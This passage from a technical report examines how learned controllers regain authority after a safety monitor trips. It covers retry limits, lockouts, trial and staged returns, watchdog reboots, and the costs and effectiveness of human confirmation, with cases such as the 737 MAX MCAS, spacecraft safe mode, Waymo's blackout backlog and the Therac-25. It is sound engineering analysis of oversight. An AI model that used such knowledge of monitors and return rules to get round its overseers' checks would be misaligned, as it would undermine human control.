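Counters in many separate plants can also lock out at the same time. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a case from July 2024 in which a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed and left a permanent fault. The line was set to try reconnecting three times at each end, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one lowered the voltage nearby for less than a tenth of a second.

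Many data centres in the area had counters of their own. Typically, if the counter detects three voltage dips within a minute, the data centre switches to its backup supply and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid for hours. Each system worked as its designers intended, but the recloser's retries had caused enough dips to reach the data centres' limit.

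Shalin Savalia, a data centre power engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry should retire counters that keep a site off the grid for hours. He also wants utilities to publish their reconnection sequences so that data centres can allow for them. The second proposal applies directly to learned controllers, because if a plant's power supply, network connection or cooling has its own retry sequence, the controller's limit has to allow for it, or one outside fault will count as several trips.

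One trip can also cause others. PJM, the grid operator whose area includes Virginia, reports that in July 2026 a single fault led data centres to drop 2,970 megawatts of demand. This disturbed the voltage so much that a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, also disconnected. PJM does not blame counters for this event. Where controllers share a plant, one controller's trip could similarly cause its neighbour to trip, and the second trip would go on the neighbour's record.

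### Sorting trips by cause

A design can also sort trips by cause. After a trip for a listed cause, the system moves to Fallback and may return by itself. After any other trip, it goes straight to Locked out. Power companies sort trips this way too. Under standard practice, a line with sources at both ends may reconnect at high speed only if a high-speed trip disconnected every end, because after a slower trip the ends may no longer be in step.

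Immediate lockout of a learned controller is most justified by problems that undermine the argument for automatic return, such as disagreeing sensors, a plant that does not behave as its model predicts, or a fallback that started late. If the monitor caught an unsafe command with its full margin, the controller could qualify for a retry.

The redesign of the Boeing 737 MAX sorts failures in this way. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilts the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. This makes the control column feel heavier, as US rules require. According to a review of the aircraft by the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the original system relied on one angle-of-attack sensor and pushed the nose down if that sensor was stuck at a high value. The pilots could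 oppose it with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Each command moved the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees further, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several commands the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

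The redesigned system compares two sensors and has a much stricter reset:

- MCAS may activate once for each high angle of attack. It becomes available again only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold, and the pilots' switch no longer resets it.
- If the pilots interrupt a command, MCAS may resume afterwards, but the total movement cannot exceed that of one command.
- If the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. A warning light comes on, and the system records an item for maintenance.
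- MCAS also stays off for the rest of the flight if the stabiliser has moved too far from where it was at the first activation. The system updates that starting position after a minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight at a normal angle.

In this report's terms, an ordinary activation clears automatically once its cause is gone, while a sensor disagreement latches. The limit on total movement works like a retry budget, but it counts degrees of movement instead of activations.

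MCAS is a fixed control law rather than a learned controller, and it was interrupted by pilots rather than a monitor, but its reset logic is still relevant. The original design treated the end of a pilot's intervention as a signal to start again, even though the pilot had intervened to stop it. A learned controller could have the same flaw if it resumed whenever an operator let go of the manual controls. The limit on total movement is also relevant, because several retries can cause harm together even if each is harmless alone.

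Boeing gave up little with the lockout, because MCAS matters only in situations that an airliner rarely enters, and the aircraft can fly without it. Locking out a learned controller that runs a plant all day would be a much greater loss.

### A trial without authority

A design can also test the learned controller before giving it back control, as the original Simplex system did with new programs. This adds a state, Trial, between Fallback and Learned, in which the monitor checks the learned controller's commands but the plant carries out the fallback's. After a set number of acceptable commands in a row, the learned controller regains authority. An unacceptable one sends the system back to Fallback, or to Locked out if this keeps happening. (The same period can supply examples for retraining.)

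A short trial is weak evidence that a controller is safe. Suppose the rover's network passes 30 seconds of checks at ten commands a second. Those 300 successes in a row rule out only error rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. An error rate of 1% would still mean an unsafe command every ten seconds on average. Even this limit assumes that the 300 commands are independent tests, but commands a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

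The situation that caused the trip may not recur during the trial, especially as the fallback drives slowly and keeps away from obstacles. Phan and colleagues' return condition simulates the states that the network's own commands would create, which the trial does not test, but the trial uses the real plant and sensors. A design could require both the simulation and the trial.

The redesigned 737 MAX has two flight control computers. The standby computer continuously calculates stabiliser commands, which are used only for comparison with the active computer's output. If the two differ for a total of one second, the standby takes over and blocks the active computer's commands. Both computers use the same data, so the comparison can expose a faulty chip but not a wrong sensor reading. Comparing a learned controller with a copy of itself would have the same limitation, and the two would also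 share any flaw in the network.

### Returning in stages

Some faults appear only when a command has a real effect, so a test may need to give the controller a little authority. Power companies test lines in a similar way with a pulse-recloser, which sends a brief pulse of current into a line before reconnecting it. *Event Analysis of Pulse-reclosers in Distribution Systems Through Sparse Representation* (2017) describes a recorded case in which the pulses met a permanent fault on one conductor and the device left all three conductors disconnected.

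A staged return gives the learned controller limited authority first and more later. The state machine replaces the Learned state with a series of stages. The controller moves up a stage after a set time without a trip, and a trip sends it back to Fallback or locks it out.

One way to limit authority is to mix the two controllers' commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes this to avoid sudden changes when control passes from one controller to the other. With d for the learned controller's command and b for the fallback's, the actuators receive

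u = w·d + (1 − w)·b.

An ordinary Simplex system gives the network's command a weight w of either 1 or 0. A staged return could raise w from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1. But a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the network's command steers left around a post and the fallback's command steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. The monitor therefore has to check the mixed command.

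A simpler way is to cap what the learned controller may do. The rover with brakes worn to 0.75 m/s² hit an obstacle at top speed. If its speed were capped at 0.4 m/s for the first few minutes, the interlock would trip 0.26 m from an obstacle and the rover would stop after about 0.11 m, leaving a gap of 0.15 m instead of the intended 0.21 m. That 6 cm shortfall would reveal the worn brakes before the rover was going fast enough to crash.

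The cap has the same weakness as the trial, since running at low speed will not reveal a flaw that appears only at high speed. The monitor can compensate by being stricter just after each promotion. *Improving Distribution System Reliability With High Density Coordination and Automatic System Restoration* (2022) describes power lines that work this way. After a fault opens a group of breakers, they close one at a time, and each newly closed breaker switches to a faster tripping mode. If the fault is just beyond it, that breaker disconnects again before the ones behind it need to react.

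### Rebooting the control computer first

If the control software has crashed or frozen, the obvious remedy is to restart it. Ordinary Simplex can't keep the plant safe if the crash also stops its trusted parts, the fallback and the switching logic. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault can stop both along with the learned controller.

*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which the whole computer can be rebooted while the plant is running. At the end of each control cycle, a small trusted program resets a hardware timer, called a watchdog, if the fallback and the switching logic have both finished on time. Otherwise, the timer expires and reboots the computer from read-only memory.

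During a reboot nothing computes new commands, so the actuators hold the last one. The switching logic therefore accepts a command from the learned controller only if the plant would remain safe if the actuators held that command through a full reboot. If the control cycle is 50 milliseconds and a reboot takes 250, the plant must stay within its limits for all 300 milliseconds, and the fallback must be able to handle the plant's state both 50 and 300 milliseconds after the command.

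The time a reboot takes limits where the method can work. At top speed the rover would travel 0.2 m during a 250-millisecond reboot, so its trip distance would grow from 0.41 m to about 0.61 m. If the reboot took more than about two seconds, the rover would have to trip before the obstacle came within its sensors' 2 m range. Jagtap and colleagues had to rewrite the start-up software to cut the reboot time from seconds to 250 milliseconds.

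They tested the design on a small laboratory helicopter and a simulated inverted pendulum, with seven kinds of fault. Three were failures in the learned controller's program, such as missing or extreme commands, and switching to the fallback was enough to handle them. The other four, including a frozen operating system, led to a reboot, after which the system carried on. The fallback always runs the first cycle after a reboot. After that, the learned controller may resume as soon as its commands pass the check, without anyone's approval.

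A reboot clears faults in the computer's temporary state, such as a program that never releases a shared device. It can't repair the network's weights, because it reloads the same ones, and it can't fix a sensor or a brake. Jagtap and colleagues also exclude hardware faults and any fault that changes what the trusted programs compute. An input that crashed the software may crash it again if it is still present after the reboot. The same input could also crash the backup controller, so *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a design that detects the failure before the backup processes that input.

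Repeated crashes are the most serious case. The safety proof assumes that no system fault occurs for a short time after each reboot, so that the fallback can issue at least one command. If the computer crashes every time it starts, the plant keeps following its last command indefinitely. A reboot counter could detect this, but both the counter and the system that takes over would have to run on separate hardware. On the rover, a relay could apply the brakes after the third reboot in a minute.

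### Objections from both sides

Those who want a person to approve every return object that retries put extra demands on the interlock. If the interlock fails one time in 100, the 1,000 first trips in the invented example lead to about ten failures. Allowing a single retry adds between one and two more, and allowing unlimited retries adds more than nine. The increase from one retry is modest, but it may still be unacceptable where a failure could kill someone.

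A retry can do damage even when the interlock works perfectly. Reconnecting a line that has a permanent fault near a power station puts a heavy load on the turbine shafts, according to NERC, and the breaker can only limit how long the load lasts. A learned controller that makes a pump start and stop abruptly would wear out the pump in a similar way. For plants like these, designers have to consider the harm from each trip as well as the chance of an accident.

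Supporters of automatic return object that a lockout is most likely in the worst conditions, when the controller may be most useful. GE Grid Solutions says that lines must reconnect promptly during lightning storms, but storms also use up the lines' retries. The rover has the same problem on a sunny afternoon. With one retry allowed, 540 of every 1,000 first trips would end in a lockout, and 450 of those lockouts would be needless.

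How much this matters depends on the fallback. A rover that spends the afternoon on its fallback just works slowly. The artificial pancreas is a harder case, because its fallback switches the pump off. An illness that makes blood sugar erratic could trip the interlock several times in a night and cause a lockout. Even with an alarm, the pump would then stay off until somebody woke up and responded.

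A lockout doesn't have to remove all authority. After its last retry, the artificial pancreas could let the network deliver small doses up to a fixed total until someone responds, much as the redesigned MCAS limits total movement. This would be reasonable after repeated boundary trips if the sensors agree. If the glucose sensor is suspect, even a small dose could be dangerous, so the pump should stay off while the alarm sounds.

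## What waiting for a person costs

Any rule that requires a person to confirm the return of control has a drawback, as the night-time lockout of the artificial pancreas shows. Whether the rule is still worthwhile depends on a few quantities that engineers can estimate, or at least put limits on.

### Comparing the two choices

Suppose the monitor has just taken authority from a learned controller and the plant is safe on its fallback. Write

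- p for the probability that a fault persists,
- d for the probability that a person's check catches the fault if there is one,
- C for the expected loss from returning authority to a faulty controller,
- T for the delay in hours until the check is complete,
- c for the extra cost of each hour on the fallback,
- h for the cost of the check itself, such as an engineer's time.

If authority returns at once, the expected loss is pC. If the system waits, the plant pays cT + h whatever happens, and the person still misses a fault with probability 1 − d. The expected loss is then

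cT + h + p(1 − d)C.

The check pays when this is less than pC. Subtracting p(1 − d)C from both sides leaves

p·d·C > c·T + h.

This is the inequality from the case for a manual return, written with different symbols. C combines the chance that the protection fails with the harm that would follow, and cT + h replaces the single figure for the cost of waiting.

It assumes that the fallback is safe for the whole delay and that each hour on the fallback costs the same. It also assumes that a person who finds a fault can fix it, at no greater cost than if the fault had come to light later, and that the person never refuses to restore a sound controller.

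### A worked example

Take an invented chemical plant where the physical interlock fails on one demand in 100, and where a failure would cause a 50 million dollar accident. If a faulty controller would make one more demand on the interlock before somebody dealt with it, C is 500,000 dollars. Let p be 0.1 and d be 0.6. The plant loses 2,000 dollars for each hour on its fallback, the check takes three hours, and the engineer costs 500 dollars. The two sides are then

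0.1 × 0.6 × 500,000 = 30,000 dollars,

2,000 × 3 + 500 = 6,500 dollars.

The check is clearly worthwhile, and would be for any delay up to 14.75 hours. But if the person catches only one fault in ten, the check is worth 5,000 dollars, which is less than it costs. The break-even value of d is 0.13. The answer therefore depends heavily on how good human checks are, which needs separate evidence. It also depends heavily on p, which can rise steeply after a second trip. If p were two thirds, even a check that catches one fault in ten would be worth about 33,000 dollars.

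The figure for C is probably too low if nobody is counting trips. A faulty controller that made ten demands before anyone acted would have a 9.6% chance of causing the accident, and C would be about 4.8 million dollars. A retry limit reduces C by getting a person involved sooner.

The comparison so far also favors the human check because it assumes the alternative is no check at all. Suppose software can replay the recorded trip through the controller within seconds, and this catches half of all persistent faults. Among controllers that pass, the probability of a fault is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If the person would still catch 60% of the remaining faults, the human check is worth about 15,800 dollars. If the person mostly finds the same faults as the software and catches only 20% of the rest, it is worth about 5,300 dollars, which is less than it costs.

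### When the person wrongly refuses

Real confirmers sometimes keep a sound controller off. Let r be the probability of this and R the cost each time. The check then pays only if

p·d·C > c·T + h + (1 − p)·r·R.

Suppose the engineer wrongly refuses one sound controller in five, and each mistake keeps the plant on its fallback for another day, at a cost of 48,000 dollars. This adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 48,000 = 8,640 dollars, bringing the total cost to 15,140 dollars, still about half of what the check is worth. If each mistake keeps the plant on its fallback for a week, the total is almost 67,000 dollars and the check loses money. The check breaks even at a delay of about 65 hours per mistake.

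Someone who refused every controller would catch every fault, so a high d is good only if r is low. A second opinion within a day or two would limit R, and in this example that would matter more than speeding up the first check.

### Fallbacks that run out

A constant cost per hour suits a plant that can stay on its fallback indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of safe states for vehicles, such as a stopped car, a fixed-wing aircraft flying in circles, and a spacecraft coasting in a safe orbit. A parked rover can wait for weeks, but the circling aircraft can wait only until its fuel runs low, and a hovering drone has even less time.

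For plants like these, the inequality needs a term for the chance that the person is too late. Let L be the time the fallback can last and K the loss if it runs out. If response times follow an exponential distribution with mean T, the chance of a late response is e^(−L/T), and the check pays only if

p·d·C > c·T + h + K·e^(−L/T).

Suppose the chemical plant's fallback depends on a tank of cooling water, and running out would cost a million dollars. If the person takes three hours to respond on average and the water lasts 12, they will be too late 1.8% of the time. This adds about $18,300 to the expected cost of the check, which is still barely worth doing. If the water lasts only six hours, the person will be too late 13.5% of the time. This adds about $135,000, so the check costs far more than it is worth, even though the average delay is the same.

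*Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) uses the same distribution to model how long a spacecraft takes to recover from a failure. The distribution is memoryless, so if someone has not responded after three hours, the expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start. This is pessimistic if an engineer is already driving to the site, but about right if nobody has answered the phone.

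When a plant's fallback can run only for a limited time, requiring the system to wait for a person is not enough. The designers also have to specify what the system will do without anyone's approval when that time runs out. It might shut the plant down, switch to another fallback, or give the learned controller limited authority.

### Safe mode in space

Spacecraft operators have decades of experience with systems that wait for a person. When an interplanetary spacecraft detects a serious fault, it usually enters safe mode. It switches off nonessential systems, points itself to maintain enough power and a safe temperature, and waits for commands. Engineers on Earth work out what happened and command it back to normal operation. The wait is the same as for an AI controller, although the program that loses authority is normally a fixed sequence of commands.

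*Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) uses a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 spacecraft, going back to Galileo, launched in 1989. In its fitted distributions, the mean time between events was 245 days and the mean recovery took about 56 hours. At those rates, recovery takes up about 1% of a mission.

Some waits were much longer than the average. In the simplest model, more than a quarter of recoveries took over 72 hours. A model that split recoveries into two groups fitted the data better. The smaller group, about one recovery in 20, took around nine days.

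The full outage can be longer still, because it includes the time before anyone notices the fault, the investigation, other delays caused by people, and the time commands take to reach the spacecraft. Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars mission with one scheduled contact every three days. People on Earth would therefore learn of a fault a day and a half after it happened, on average. At the 99.7th percentile, a level planners might use for a cautious design, the mission lost 82 to 85 days in total. Pujari and colleagues suggest more frequent contacts and better onboard diagnosis, both of which would shorten the delay without removing the person.

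Operators can tolerate such delays because they require safe mode to outlast them. Under the design rules of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which NASA reproduces in its software engineering handbook, a spacecraft must be able to stay in its safe state for as long as the contact schedule requires, typically 14 days, and handle further faults while it waits.

However, the fallback has to work. The same handbook cites the loss of the Lewis spacecraft, which investigators attributed to a flawed safe mode in its attitude control system. The operations team had relied on that mode without proof that it worked and not monitored the spacecraft closely enough. Waiting was more dangerous than it appeared, and the inequality would not have accounted for this because it assumes a safe fallback.

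Waiting for engineers did little harm when New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports from a NASA briefing that the main computer had been compressing data and writing commands to its permanent memory, and could not do both at once. Engineers quickly found the cause and decided not to write to that memory again during the flyby. The spacecraft lost 30 of the 496 observations that remained through the end of the close approach, and none of the 30 was essential. The mission's leaders chose to skip most of them so that the team could concentrate on preparing for the flyby.

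In October 2016, Juno entered safe mode about 13 hours before a close pass of Jupiter. NASA JPL's *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby* reports that it collected none of the science data planned for that pass, though the spacecraft was healthy. By April 2025, according to NASA, Juno had unexpectedly entered safe mode four times at Jupiter and had recovered fully each time.

Some missions can lose more than data. An ion engine pushes gently for weeks or months at a time, and safe mode switches it off. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) warns that missing a planned period of thrust can end a mission, depending on how much time and fuel remain. Mission planners can reduce this danger by choosing a trajectory that tolerates interruptions. In the inequality, this lowers the loss from each hour of delay but not the number of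 hours.

### Manoeuvres that cannot wait

Mission teams often disable or change safe mode when a delay would ruin the mission, and this has been accepted practice for decades. NASA JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) says that, except during critical events, the main purpose of automatic protection is to put the spacecraft in a safe state where it can receive commands. Under current JPL rules, if the ground can't help during an essential event, the spacecraft should restore whatever functions it needs and complete the event by itself.

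In October 2013, NASA's lunar orbiter LADEE had to fire its engine on time to enter orbit around the Moon. According to *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, by Cannon, Berg and colleagues, the mission could still have met most of its science objectives if the burn had started five minutes late. After a 15-minute delay it could have met only the minimum, and after more than 20 minutes it would not have been viable. Safe mode would have turned the spacecraft away from the direction it needed for the burn.

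The team therefore disabled most of the automatic responses and had the software report faults instead. The control program would keep its authority unless a person intervened, which reversed the usual default. But if the program that estimated the spacecraft's orientation stopped responding, the computer would now reboot instead of just reporting the problem, because the burn could not succeed without a good estimate.

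The team also cut the time a human response would take. The spacecraft would come out from behind the Moon about five minutes before the burn, leaving too little time to diagnose a fault properly, so engineers wrote and rehearsed the responses in advance. If the engine failed to start, they would try every likely remedy without first working out which one was needed. To avoid interrupting a good burn because of a bad sensor, they would act only if at least four of five readings showed that the engine was not firing. They also added a second systems engineer to watch for faults, using more staff to make the check faster. The burn went to plan, so these responses were never used.

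New Horizons went further and returned control automatically. For nine days around its Pluto flyby, it used a mode called the Encounter State. Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* that a serious fault during the cruise to Pluto would stop the command sequence and make the spacecraft wait for instructions, but in the Encounter State the sequence would keep running. A radio signal from Pluto took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so waiting for a reply would have taken about nine hours, while an automatic reboot took about seven minutes.

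The planners arranged the flyby around that recovery time. They scheduled each essential observation more than once, at least seven minutes apart, so that one reboot could not disrupt every attempt. They also started the sequence early enough that, if a fault put the spacecraft into safe mode just before the start, people would have time to find a fix and restart the sequence before the essential observations. When the July fault occurred, there was still time for a human check.

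A monitor that trips needlessly at such a moment can do great damage. In December 1998 the NEAR spacecraft began the largest of the burns meant to put it into orbit around the asteroid Eros. NASA's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of 1998* (2004) explains that the engine's normal start-up jolt exceeded a safety threshold that engineers had set too low. The spacecraft aborted the burn and entered safe mode. The abort script lacked a command, the spacecraft began to turn abnormally, and controllers lost contact for 27 hours. NEAR flew past Eros three days after the failed burn. It did not enter orbit until February 2000, almost 14 months later (Cheng, *Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous*).

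An automatic retry would probably not have saved the burn, because the jolt was normal and would have exceeded the same threshold again. The team needed a better threshold, or a monitor that ignored the first moments of the burn.

### When every machine asks at once

If many machines share a few confirmers, T depends on how many of them are requesting confirmation, as well as on the plant and the person. Suppose one operator can handle 30 requests an hour, and that requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer. In the standard queueing model, the mean time to an answer is 1/(30 − λ) hours, where λ is the number of requests per hour. At 15 requests an hour this is four minutes, and at 27 it is 20 minutes. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing.

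On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely on learned software, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion.

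The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

No interlock had tripped, and some of the cars may have been stuck in traffic rather than waiting for an answer. But the case shows two weaknesses in a simple estimate of waiting costs. Whether it is safe for a car to stay stopped depends on where it is, and it isn't safe in front of a fire engine. Much of the cost also fell on other people, so a company that counted only its own lost fares would set c too low.

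Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Its main remedy was to reduce the need for them by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. It told the city's supervisors that it had also changed how it prioritised problems, but would not disclose how many remote operators it had per vehicle. Without that ratio, nobody outside the company can estimate how long the queue would be next time.

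### Insulin pumps that hand back the work

With an insulin pump, the person who has to restore automatic control is often the patient. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* describes hybrid closed-loop pumps, in which an algorithm adjusts the background supply of insulin and gives corrective doses, while the user still enters doses for meals. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first to go on sale, in 2016. Its algorithm is a designed control law, not a trained network, but it can also lose control of the pump, and someone may then have to restore it.

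The early system needed that help often. In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, a three-month trial with children aged 7 to 13, the pump left automatic mode 5.8 times per child per week, a rate of about 300 times a year. Prolonged high blood sugar was among the main causes. No child had severe low blood sugar during the trial, but the children and their parents had to do a lot of work.

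Medtronic's later systems left automatic mode much less often. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports on a trial with adolescents and adults, and *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 people in everyday life.

| System and users | Exits per person per week | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| 670G, children in a trial | 5.8 | 80.6% (median) |
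| Advanced system, adolescents and adults in a trial | 1.2 | over 94% |
| 780G, everyday users | 0.9 | 94.1% (mean) |

The groups differ, so the table overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount. Still, adolescents in the later trial had only 1.6 exits a week.

The most common recorded causes of exit from automatic control in the later trial, apart from users turning it off themselves, were that nobody had calibrated the glucose sensor or that the sensor had expired. To restore automatic control, the user had to calibrate the sensor, normally with a fingerstick blood test, or replace it. In both cases the pump had first spent time in Safe Basal, a temporary state that gives a limited background supply of insulin, and had switched to the user's own manual settings only when that time ran out.

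High blood sugar was no longer among the three most common causes of exits, which suggests that the designers had stopped the algorithm from exiting when it could still help. About a quarter of exits happened overnight, or roughly one every three weeks for each person. Among everyday users of the 780G, the system caused only 0.4 exits a week, and users caused the rest.

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using the algorithm within three to six months. Their reasons included an unexpectedly heavy workload and frustration with the technology, as well as cost, supply problems, and discomfort from wearing the device. Nobody knows how many would have continued if the pump had needed less attention.

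*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children using hybrid closed-loop pumps. The children spent 78% of the time in automatic mode after four weeks, but 63% after six months. Six stopped using automatic mode within six months, and four more gave up the system later.

The inequality misses this effect because it treats each trip separately. A single fingerstick test is a small burden, and a user might accept each one. But 300 requests a year can lead the user to turn off the algorithm for good and lose its benefit on all the days when nothing was wrong. A designer who wants to keep human confirmation for serious faults therefore has a reason to remove it for trivial ones.

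### Seconds from the ground

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, is the extreme case, because nobody has time to confirm anything. When a student pilot blacked out in May 2016, his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, recognized the problem almost immediately and radioed "two recover" three times, but he could act only through the student, who could not hear him. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

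The system intervenes late on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not find an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, much as some patients turned off their pumps.

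Control returns automatically, but the system tells the pilot when a manoeuvre starts and ends. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off. A conscious pilot can therefore overrule the system. If a fault disables the system, it becomes available again once the fault has cleared.

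The system could hardly wait in the middle of the manoeuvre for the pilot to show that he is conscious. A 5g pull-up is safe for a few seconds, but an aircraft that kept pulling up would lose speed and eventually control. To wait for confirmation, the system would need a second fallback after the pull-up, such as level flight on autopilot. Without one, if the pilot remained unconscious, the best hope would be that the system recovered the aircraft again the next time it dived.

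A second fallback would be easier to justify if a neural network were flying the same aircraft, because waiting would not interfere with a pilot. After the pull-up, the aircraft could circle clear of the terrain while someone on the ground examined why the interlock had tripped. With two hours of spare fuel and a mean response time of half an hour, the exponential model gives a 1.8% chance that nobody answers in time. For that case, the designers would have to choose in advance between landing automatically, if the fallback can do that, and returning control to the network.

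## How much a human check catches

In the chemical plant example, waiting for an engineer was worthwhile only if the engineer would catch at least 13% of persistent faults. In one large experiment, reviewers who had already answered 50 requests fell below even that low rate.

An approval is evidence only if the person would have been less likely to give it to a faulty controller. With p again for the probability that a fault persists, and d and r for the chances that the person refuses a faulty and a sound controller, the probability of a fault after an approval is

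p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

If p is 0.1, d is 0.6 and r is 0.2, an approval lowers the probability from 10% to 5.3%. It stays at 10% if the confirmer approves everything, and also if the confirmer refuses half of all controllers at random, so frequent refusals don't show that a check works.

### What a real check requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who oversee an AI system need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. The person confirming a return of control therefore needs information the monitor lacked, time to use it, the competence to judge it, and the freedom to refuse.

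A human check adds only delay if the operator just reads the monitor's own figures off a screen. Reading a separate gauge at the tank gives an independent measurement, but it doesn't show why the network overfilled the tank, and the operator may not be competent to judge that.

The person confirming the return of control is free to refuse if a refusal keeps the controller off and they can give one without serious consequences. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people overseeing a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one. The result concerns how people felt, not how many faults they caught, but a confirmer who feels that way has little reason to investigate.

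### The Therac-25

The best-documented failure of a confirmation step involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had left out hardware interlocks that protected patients on the earlier Therac-20, and relied more on software.

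The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient could receive a huge dose.

When the software detected a problem, it either suspended or paused the treatment. A "suspend" required a complete reset. After a "pause", used for problems the software treated as less serious, the operator only had to press the P key, for "proceed". The operator could do this up to five times before the machine suspended treatment, which was in effect a retry limit with a person confirming each retry.

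Several things made pressing P a habit. Pauses were common, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. Most malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. She also said her instructors had told her of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

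In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a radiation therapy machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P four times, each time expecting to deliver the missing treatment. After the fifth pause the machine suspended treatment, and a hospital technician found nothing wrong with it. Staff treated six more patients with it that day. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient whose treatment was suspended had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical single dose is about 200.

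Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, so that operators could no longer clear them by pressing one key, P. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three, which still let operators press P without knowing what had happened.

In March 1986 a machine in Tyler, Texas, stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Leveson and Turner report that the display showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested, so the operator pressed P. The patient had already received an overdose and was trying to get off the table when the beam came on again. The reading was low because the intense beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it, so even a careful operator would have seen a display suggesting that the patient needed more radiation.

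The hospital then made a much more serious check, taking the machine out of service for about two weeks. Two AECL engineers tested it for a day, an independent firm looked for electrical faults, and the hospital's physicist checked the calibration. None of them found the problem. The machine went back into service on 7 April, and on 11 April it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

The people who checked the Therac-25 had time, expertise and the power to keep it off, but they didn't know which keystrokes had caused the fault. After the second accident, the physicist and the operator worked out that the fault occurred when she quickly corrected the treatment mode. The program could then leave the beam set for X-rays while it moved the turntable to the electron position. The Therac-20 had the same bug, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, and the only result was blown fuses.

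The Therac-25 case shows that people catch little without the right information, whether they approve quickly or investigate at length. Leveson and Turner conclude that operators cannot be responsible for verifying software unless they have some means of detecting its errors. However, the Therac-25 ran a fixed program, and an accident investigation cannot show how often similar checks succeed.

### Following a machine's advice

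Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

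| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A return screen that displays "fault cleared, safe to resume" could mislead an engineer in the same way, especially if the message has been right for months.

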